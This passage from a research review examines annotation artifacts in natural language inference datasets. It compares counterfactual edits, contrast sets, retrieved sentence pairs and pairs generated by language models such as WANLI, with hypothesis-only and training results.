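Editing hypotheses doesn't guarantee this, because each label has its own hypothesis. If workers create contradictions by inserting "not", they add a cue to the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a neural network on hypotheses alone and tested it on both kinds of edit. The fourth column below combines their first two results, weighted by the number of pairs.

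| Hypotheses used for training | Original pairs | Revised premises | Originals and revised premises together | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from SNLI | 69.0% | 15.4% | 33.3% | 53.2% |
| 8,300 from SNLI | 60.2% | 20.5% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| 8,300 from originals and all revisions | 44.0% | 25.8% | 31.9% | 43.2% |
| 6,600 from revisions only | 32.4% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 33.4% |

The majority baseline is about 35% for each kind of test pair. The combined scores in the fourth column are all close to a third, as the argument predicts. (They should be exactly a third, so a few sets in the data are probably imperfect.)

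The 15.4% in the first row is below chance because the originals were left out. The classifier gets both premise edits wrong when it guesses a hypothesis's original label, and gets one of the two right when it guesses another label. A classifier that is right about 69% of the originals should then score about 15.5% on the edits. Premise edits without their originals reverse the old cues, and a classifier trained on them could learn to avoid the original label. A builder should keep all three versions and put them together in either the training set or the test set. If two are in the training set and the third is in the test set, a model can find the missing label by elimination.

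The revised hypotheses still contain many of SNLI's cues. A classifier trained on SNLI labeled 53.2% of these hypotheses correctly, far above the baseline. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the combined data still beat the baseline by about nine points on the revised hypotheses and the originals. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton report that this training brings such a classifier down to roughly chance. It scored 34.5% on the revised pairs as a whole, but that figure averages a low score on revised premises and a high one on revised hypotheses.

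The last row doesn't show that hypothesis edits are free of artifacts either. Half of its training data pairs the original hypotheses with every label except their original one, which teaches a model the reverse of SNLI's cues and could cancel out any cues in the revised hypotheses. A fair test would be to train a classifier on revised hypotheses alone.

Gardner and colleagues derive a more general rule for tasks with two labels. If edits change the label half the time, whichever words they affect, the edited examples contain no single-word cues. The derivation makes strong assumptions, which they admit real edits won't meet. They compared two collections of expert edits. In one, made from yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label a little under half the time for the typical word, and almost no words were significantly skewed towards one label afterwards. In the other, made from film reviews,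 every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were as skewed as the originals. The three-premise design achieves a similar balance for NLI because each hypothesis keeps its original label in one pair out of three.

### Cues that premise edits can leave

Premise edits can still create a word-overlap cue. Changing "elderly woman" to "elderly person" in the premise made the hypothesis neutral, but it also removed a word that the two sentences shared. Deleting the pocket from a premise about a girl with a tennis ball in her pocket had the same effect on the label and the overlap. If workers usually make neutral pairs this way, and make entailments by copying words from the hypothesis into the premise, a classifier that uses only word overlap will do well.

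Premises alone can also give away the label. When workers turned entailments or contradictions into neutral pairs, the words they most often added to the premise included "person", "near" and "something". When they turned neutral pairs into contradictions, their most frequent additions included "alone". A vague premise leaves more open, which fits a neutral label. This partly mirrors SNLI, where vague words in the hypothesis suggest entailment. The lists of added words don't measure how well those words predict the labels, so a builder who edits premises should train a premise-only classifier as well as one that uses only overlap.

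A model that could detect edited premises could also exploit them, by predicting the hypothesis's original label from the usual cues and then ruling that label out. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton checked for this by training BERT to distinguish original pairs from those with revised premises. It scored 64.8%, slightly below the majority baseline of 66.7%, so the edits don't seem to be easy to detect.

### Whether revised pairs train better models

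When Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained BERT on 8,300 original SNLI pairs, it scored 77.8% on the original test pairs but only 44.6% on those with revised premises. When they trained it on a mix of original and revised pairs, again 8,300 in total, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. This shows that revised training data helps with similarly revised test data. They also tested sentiment classifiers on reviews and tweets from other sources, and revised training data usually helped there, but they did not test NLI models on data from other sources.

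In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three kinds of data: the 8,300 original and revised pairs, five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They trained 20 models on each dataset and tested them on MultiNLI.

Models trained on the revised data did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The revised and ordinary data also gave similar results on most of the diagnostic tests. One exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label. Models trained on the revised data did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary data or even on the originals alone.

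Huang and colleagues found less variety in the revised data, which contained about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as an ordinary sample (42,500 compared with 60,200). They also assume, based on Bowman and colleagues' experiment, that editing takes about as long as writing, but it may take longer. In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's pilot, workers spent about four minutes on each revised sentence, whereas Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three hypotheses in that time. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different training, but it gives no reason to expect revised data to be cheaper.

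In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), the original researchers argue that revision should help because edits identify the words that determine the label, and models relying on these words should do better on new kinds of text. For NLI, replacing the words that people had marked as reasons for the label with random ones in the training data lowered BERT's out-of-domain accuracy by 21 to 32 points, while replacing the other words lowered it by only 2 to 6. This supports the idea that the marked words matter most, but it doesn't show that editing them produces better training data than writing new pairs, which is what Huang and colleagues tested.

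### Too few kinds of edit

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the disappointing results. Suppose the premise says that two children are eating pizza, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. A model trained on both versions learns that the verb matters. But "two" is the same in both, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the model may learn to ignore numbers. It will then miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

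They first worked this out in a simple linear model, where some features determine the label and others are only cues. If workers edit all the features that determine the label, the model learns to ignore the cues. If they edit only some of those features, the model also learns to ignore the ones they left unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, this makes revised data worse than ordinary data when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total signal, measured by squared strength.

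Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original pairs and 700 revisions. The model trained on pairs where workers had only inserted words scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits that change negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs scored 75% and 69% on the same two tests. When they included more types of edit but kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

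Larger amounts of revised data didn't help in the same way, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of edits. Revised data were better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With more data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on revised pairs and 73.8% after training on ordinary ones. For BERT, the two scores were practically equal.

The revisions also strengthened two of the best-known cues. Compared with the original data, contradictions made up a larger share of pairs whose hypothesis had a negation word, and entailments made up a larger share of pairs with over 90% overlap. Accuracy on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions fell from 63% to 56%. The negation skew probably comes from the hypothesis edits, since complete sets of three premises use each hypothesis equally often under every label and so can't cause it.

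The problem persists when language models make the edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models edit pairs in six languages from XNLI, a translated version of MultiNLI data. The models often just added a negation such as "not", which frequently failed to change the label as intended. Even in English, only 43% to 51% of the edits changed the prediction of a multilingual BERT classifier, though some of the failures may be classifier errors. Adding the edited pairs to the training data in all six languages raised English accuracy by one to two points but lowered accuracy in Swahili. The edited pairs also made the training set larger, so adding ordinary pairs might have produced the same gains.

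### Contrast sets

Edits are more clearly useful in tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who built a dataset also edit some of its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and in most cases the editors had built the dataset themselves. The researchers prefer these experts to crowd workers because the experts know which abilities the dataset is meant to test. No model is used in the editing, so the examples aren't aimed at one model's weaknesses as ANLI's are.

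The researchers report accuracy on the edited examples and a stricter measure, consistency, which is the share of sets where a model gets the original and every edit right. Models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, RoBERTa's score fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and its consistency was 59.0%. On the four datasets where they also tested people, human scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

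None of the ten datasets was an NLI corpus, but the method suits NLI well. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's test data already contain 400 hypotheses with three premises each, although crowd workers wrote the edits. On such sets, a hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on consistency because it can't give three different answers for one hypothesis. Random guessing gets all three right about 4% of the time.

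Consistency depends on the size of the sets. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency is 64% on sets of two and 51% on sets of three. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model has none, because no one can write every relevant edit. For most of their datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, an expert would need 13 to 40 hours to write two new premises for each of 400 hypotheses, plus time for someone else to check the labels.

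## Using pairs that no person wrote

Labelling a pair takes less time than writing one. If a program supplies both sentences and people only label them, the same money buys more examples, and nobody writes a sentence to fit a label. The program can pair existing sentences, or a language model can generate new ones.

### Pairing up existing sentences

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman compared MultiNLI's writing task with two ways of pairing sentences automatically. The first, retrieval, used a program that took random sentences from news or Wikipedia, found the 1,000 most similar sentences for each, and ranked the pairs by features such as shared names and subjects. The researchers tuned the ranking until an existing NLI model predicted roughly equal numbers of each label. The second, translation, used English Wikipedia sentences that an automatic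 method had matched with sentences in five other languages. Translating the foreign sentences into English gave pairs that ranged from close paraphrases to unrelated statements.

Every method had the same budget, $1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia. A written news hypothesis cost 40 cents and a label cost 17.5 cents, so pairing produced more than twice as many examples. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index over distinct words.

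| | News, written | News, retrieved | Wikipedia, written | Wikipedia, retrieved | Wikipedia, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,734 | 6,627 | 2,740 | 6,174 | 6,189 |
| Entailments among them | 33.5% | 21.8% | 33.3% | 23.5% | 34.7% |
| Overlap, entailment | 23.5% | 46.6% | 31.2% | 52.7% | 41.3% |
| Overlap, contradiction | 18.4% | 21.8% | 23.4% | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Overlap, neutral | 18.1% | 23.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
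| Individual votes that match the gold label | 78.7% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 74.1% | 72.8% |

In the written pairs, "never", "no", "not" and "any" had the highest PMI for contradiction, as in MultiNLI. None of them is among the top three words for any label in the paired data, and most of the words that replaced them are weaker cues. In the retrieved Wikipedia pairs, however, "census", "population" and "2010" predict contradiction nearly as well as "any" does in the written pairs, probably because Wikipedia describes thousands of towns in the same words, so a search for similar sentences pairs towns with different populations.

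Word overlap, however, became a much stronger cue. In the written news pairs, entailments have about 5 points more overlap than contradictions, and in the retrieved ones they have 25 points more. This is hard to avoid, because two sentences that people wrote independently rarely entail each other unless they are nearly the same sentence. In one retrieved entailment, both sentences are news reports that GrandMet owns Burger King, and they differ in only a few words. A search program can only pick from existing sentences, so it can't leave out details or choose new words as a person writing an entailment can.

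### Hypothesis-only scores on small sets

Vania and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. The paired data have unequal numbers of each label, so the majority baseline differs between test sets. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on a sample of 2,750 MultiNLI hypotheses.

| Test set | Majority baseline | Trained on the same source | Trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
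| News, written | 38.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| News, retrieved | 44.3% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| Wikipedia, written | 35.5% | 32.1% | 50.4% |
| Wikipedia, retrieved | 45.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| Wikipedia, translated | 40.5% | 32.4% | 36.2% |

Only the written news pairs seem to have cues that a classifier can learn from their own training set. But a low score doesn't mean that the pairs have no cues. The classifier trained on the written Wikipedia pairs scored 32.1%, exactly the share of contradictions in the test set. Its scores on the other four new test sets also equal their shares of contradictions, so it must have answered "contradiction" every time. The classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 50.4% on the same Wikipedia hypotheses, so they do contain cues, but 2,740 examples were too few for RoBERTa to learn them reliably.

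The classifiers for the paired data may have failed in the same way, even with about 6,000 examples. The test sets are also small, at 219 to 234 pairs each, so the margin of error is six or seven points. The researchers warn that these numbers might not be very informative. But the MultiNLI classifier never beats always guessing the most frequent label on the paired data, which shows that MultiNLI's cues are of no use there.

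### The paired data as training data

When given both sentences as input, RoBERTa models trained on the written news pairs averaged 56.6% over nine NLI test sets. Models trained on the retrieved news pairs averaged 52.8%, despite having more than twice as many training examples. For Wikipedia, models trained on written and retrieved pairs scored nearly the same (53.6% and 53.8%), and models trained on translated pairs scored lower (48.7%).

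The differences were larger when the researchers used the data for intermediate training before five SuperGLUE tasks. The written pairs raised RoBERTa's average score by 0.3 points (news) and lowered it by 0.5 points (Wikipedia), while the paired data lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3 points. Much of the largest drop came from one pronoun task, where the score fell by 16 points. With BERT, all five datasets helped slightly and about equally.

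Vania and colleagues conclude that having crowdworkers write examples is still the best option known for training data. The overlap cue could explain the result, but so could noisier labels, since people agreed less about the paired sentences than about the written ones and each training pair had only one label. Nobody has tested whether retrieval works better if the program also searches for entailments with little overlap and non-entailments with a lot of overlap.

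### Language models that do SNLI's task

A language model can write new sentences, not only near-copies. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave four models the instructions that SNLI's crowd writers had received, including the sample hypotheses about the two dogs. Each model had to return one hypothesis per label for every caption. They used a third of the captions in SNLI's training set and all of those in its evaluation set, which gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

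The researchers then checked the labels of 300 pairs from each model. They dropped PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels, and kept Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They didn't filter the individual pairs. The table compares the pairs from these three models with SNLI pairs for the same captions. The last three columns show BERT's hypothesis-only accuracies. Guessing gets about 33%.

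| Writer | Labels judged correct | Naive Bayes, same writer | BERT, same writer | BERT, trained on SNLI | BERT, trained on this writer, tested on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd writers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% | 70% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 65% |

GPT-4's pairs had the most accurate labels and also the strongest cues. BERT could label 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly without seeing the captions, so a test made this way would measure almost nothing about inference.

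The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each is a single writer, while SNLI had about 2,500. A classifier trained and tested on one person's hypotheses would probably also score higher than 72%. But personal habits can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier trained on SNLI was not trained on GPT-4's writing and still labelled 88% of it correctly, 16 points more than on SNLI itself. GPT-4 seems to use the crowd's methods more consistently than the crowd did. The models also share cues with one another. For example, BERT trained on Llama 2's hypotheses scored 81% on GPT-4's. Mixing the output of several models will therefore dilute the cues less than it would if each model had its own.

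### The same methods, repeated more often

The telltale words suggest that the models write hypotheses for each label much as people do. Their entailments are vague, with words like "person", "activity" and "outdoors". Their neutral hypotheses add a purpose, a feeling or a relationship ("trying", "enjoying", "friends"). Román Jaimes lists "going to" and "practicing for" among SNLI's cues for neutral, and "going" and "practicing" are also cues in the models' hypotheses. The models' contradictions describe an activity that excludes the one in the caption.

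The models use the same words at different rates. For each model, the table gives one strong cue per label and the share of the cue's occurrences that have that label.

| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | "person" (81% of 22,264) | "Someone" (100% of 4,092) | "celebrity" (92% of 2,359) |
| Mistral 7B | "There" (99% of 16,707) | "may" (98% of 3,815) | "sitting" (83% of 14,564) |
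| GPT-4 | "outdoors" (97% of 8,182) | "to" (85% of 7,087) | "swimming" (92% of 16,281) |

Each model wrote about 44,500 hypotheses per label, and roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. By comparison, "sleeping", SNLI's most frequent telltale word, occurs in about 3% of crud workers' contradictions for the same captions. The phrases "swimming in a pool" in GPT-4's data and "sitting on a bench" in Mistral's each appear more than 10,000 times. This concentration makes the cues very easy to learn. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words scores over 60% on each model's hypotheses but barely beats the baseline on SNLI.

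Part of the repetition comes from the set-up. SNLI's writers could read an FAQ that warned them against reusing a sentence. Each model got one caption at a time, with no record of its earlier answers, so it could not adjust after writing thousands of sentences about people swimming. Someone building a corpus could give the model several captions at once, or a list of phrases it has used too often, though neither study tried either approach.

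Some of the cues may come from the samples in the prompt, which appear twice, once in the instructions and once to show the output format. People also seem to copy samples, and Proebsting and Poliak point out that language models often do. In Mistral's data, "The", "sitting" and "couch", all from the sample contradiction, are cues for contradiction. "There" and "outdoors", from the sample entailment, are cues for entailment in both Mistral's and GPT-4's data. But only ten of the 90 words in the three models' lists of top cues occur in the sample hypotheses, and some of those ten are common words such as "to". "Swimming" and "pool" don't occur anywhere in the prompt. Copying therefore explains at most some of the cues. Because the study used a single prompt, it doesn't show how much would change with other samples.

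The results also favour the task over haste as the explanation for human writers' cues, because language models use the same methods when given the same task, and haste doesn't apply to them. This evidence isn't independent of human writing, though, because the models were trained on human text, which may have included SNLI. Their hypotheses share few words with SNLI's for the same captions (the mean Jaccard index is about 0.2), so they weren't copied from the corpus, but the models could have picked up its style.

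In the extended version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak looked for stereotypes by computing which words tend to accompany words for men and women. GPT-4's hypotheses link women with baking, shopping and dresses, and men with suits, football and the gym. SNLI has similar associations. Words for race and ethnicity were much less common in the models' hypotheses than in SNLI's, and their associations were unclear.

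### Instructions that rule out known cues

Newer models still reproduce the cues if they are prompted in a way that encourages it. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences in two styles. The prompt for the first style contained MultiNLI's instructions and some of its training pairs. The prompt for the second told the models to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched the intended ones.

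| | MultiNLI style | Cue-free style |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 168 | 148 |
| Contradictions with a negation word | 39% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI | 65.5% | 41.9% |

The same classifier scores 54.3% on MultiNLI, so labels are easier to predict in the imitations than in the original. The same two models wrote under both sets of instructions, and the instructions made a large difference.

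The cue-free pairs may still contain cues that MultiNLI lacks, like the "only" that replaced negation in OCNLI. Testing this would require training a classifier on several thousand cue-free hypotheses from the same models. That would be cheap, since all the commercial model queries in the study, including those that produced these hypotheses, cost $126.

The cues also affected the language models' results. With all nouns deleted, each of the eight models kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With everything except nouns and verbs deleted, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested kept a larger share on the cue-free pairs. With the full text, the models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs, so they didn't need the cues to get the right answer.

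### Letting a model write both sentences

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used a language model differently. The model wrote the premise as well as the hypothesis, and people decided on the label afterwards:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label had varied most during training.
2. For each of these, they found the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. The five pairs usually required a similar kind of inference.
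3. GPT-3 received the five pairs and generated five new ones.
4. A program discarded copies and other obvious failures, then kept the half of the pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had changed most in the course of its training.
5. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining pair, and could also revise or discard it.

In one MultiNLI pair, the premise that a part has a 5% chance of being free of defects entails the hypothesis that it has a 95% chance of having a defect. From this pair and four similar ones, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

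The crowd workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, of which 107,885 were included in the corpus. Only 3.54% of these contain a revision, so GPT-3 wrote nearly all the text. This was partly deliberate, as the researchers asked for minimal changes because workers who revised freely in pilot studies often reintroduced the artifacts known from earlier corpora.

GPT-3 was bad at writing contradictions. The prompts asked for equal numbers of each label, but people labelled only 15% of the pairs as contradictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on coherent text has trouble producing two sentences that conflict.

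### Cues in WANLI

After balancing the labels, the researchers trained fastText on WANLI's hypotheses alone. It scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Some of this drop may come from label noise. The two workers' agreement on unrevised pairs was moderate (kappa 0.60), and when they chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. No classifier can predict a random choice, so this lowers the hypothesis-only score without reducing the artifacts in the hypotheses.

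In WANLI, the premise alone also helps predict the label, and a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9%. MultiNLI can't have this cue because every premise comes with all three labels, whereas each WANLI premise was written for one pair. Among single words, "not" and "no" still predict a label, as do words such as "second" and "was" that have no obvious connection to one. The prompts may be responsible, since their wording and examples differed by label. However, similarity in meaning between the two sentences predicts the label less well than it does in MultiNLI.

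Even with these reservations, labels are much harder to predict from WANLI's hypotheses alone than from the ones that language models wrote from SNLI's instructions, where word counts gave 80% to 92% accuracy. The gap of about 40 points is too large to come mainly from the studies' different classifiers and amounts of data. Language models wrote both sets of hypotheses, so the difference must come largely from how the researchers used them. WANLI's prompts contained different examples each time, its filter favoured pairs that were difficult for a MultiNLI model, and people chose the final label after reading the finished pair. No experiment has measured the effects of these three choices separately.

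### WANLI as training data

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either MultiNLI or WANLI, which is about a quarter of the size, and tested it on eight collections from other sources:

| Test set | Number of labels | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE's diagnostic set | 3 | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| ANLI | 3 | 32.4% | 41.1% |
| FEVER-NLI (fact-checking) | 3 | 68.3% | 70.1% |
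| HANS | 2 | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 2 | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| Winograd NLI (pronouns) | 2 | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| NQ-NLI (questions and answers) | 2 | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 2 | 64.7% | 85.2% |

Training on WANLI gave better results on all eight tests. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results worse on most of them. Training on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI together, with nine times as many examples, didn't match WANLI alone on any test that was out of domain for both training sets. This is the best out-of-domain result for any of the remedies, most of which gave no reliable improvement over ordinary crowd writing.

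The size of the gain is less certain. The four largest improvements are on tests with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Part of the gain on these tests could come from a change in the model's tendency to answer "entailment", which overall scores don't show. The comparison on ANLI also favours WANLI, because ANLI's writers chose pairs that fooled models trained on MultiNLI. On the diagnostic set and FEVER-NLI, where neither problem applies, the gains are 4 and 2 points.

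It is also unclear how much GPT-3 contributed, because the researchers started from the pairs that seemed most useful for training, and collecting the corpus again without one of the steps would have been too expensive.

### Labels from the model itself

The last way to reduce human work is to drop the human labels. For *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated 684,929 pairs this way. One language model generated short texts and paragraphs in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents. A second, which the researchers had adapted to the task with MultiNLI's training data, generated a hypothesis and label for each text.

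Three of the researchers labelled 500 of the pairs. The model's label matched the majority label on 80% of the pairs that had one, and on 90% of the 344 pairs where all three researchers agreed. An error rate of one in five would be too high for a test set, so people would have to relabel every pair used in one.

Models get different labels wrong in different subjects. In the SNLI experiment, their entailments were the least reliable, and the researchers accepted only 70% to 84% of them. In mathematics, the problem seems to be the neutral pairs. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) had GPT-4 write 1,157 pairs from mathematical sentences, and GPT-4 later labelled 41.4% of its own neutral pairs as entailments. Some of these must be mistakes in the later labelling, since GPT-4 recognised only 69% of the neutral pairs in a separate mathematical set, so having a model relabel its own pairs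 is a poor way to check them.

Such errors do less harm in training. Hosseini and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, Google's language model, and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets about whether a text is factually consistent with its source. The scores are averages on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | T5 small | T5 large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
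| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Generated pairs | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The generated pairs helped the small model most, and for the largest model they were no better than the three existing corpora combined. The gains are more likely due to the wider range of domains than to the number of pairs, since 392,000 generated pairs, as many as MultiNLI has, worked about as well as the full set. For a single known use, data made for that purpose can work even better. A synthetic corpus built for checking summaries brought T5 XXL to 88.1.

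None of these scores measures how many cues the generated pairs contain. There is reason to expect some, since the model that wrote the hypotheses had learned the task from MultiNLI's crowd writers. T5 XXL scored 91.8% on MultiNLI after training on the generated pairs and 92.1% after training on MultiNLI itself, so the two corpora must be very alike. A smaller generator that the researchers tried first often copied part of the premise for an entailment and inserted a negation for a contradiction. They judged the larger generator's hypotheses more creative. They didn't release the corpus, so anyone who wants to measure its cues would have to generate a similar one and run the hypothesis-only and overlap tests on that.
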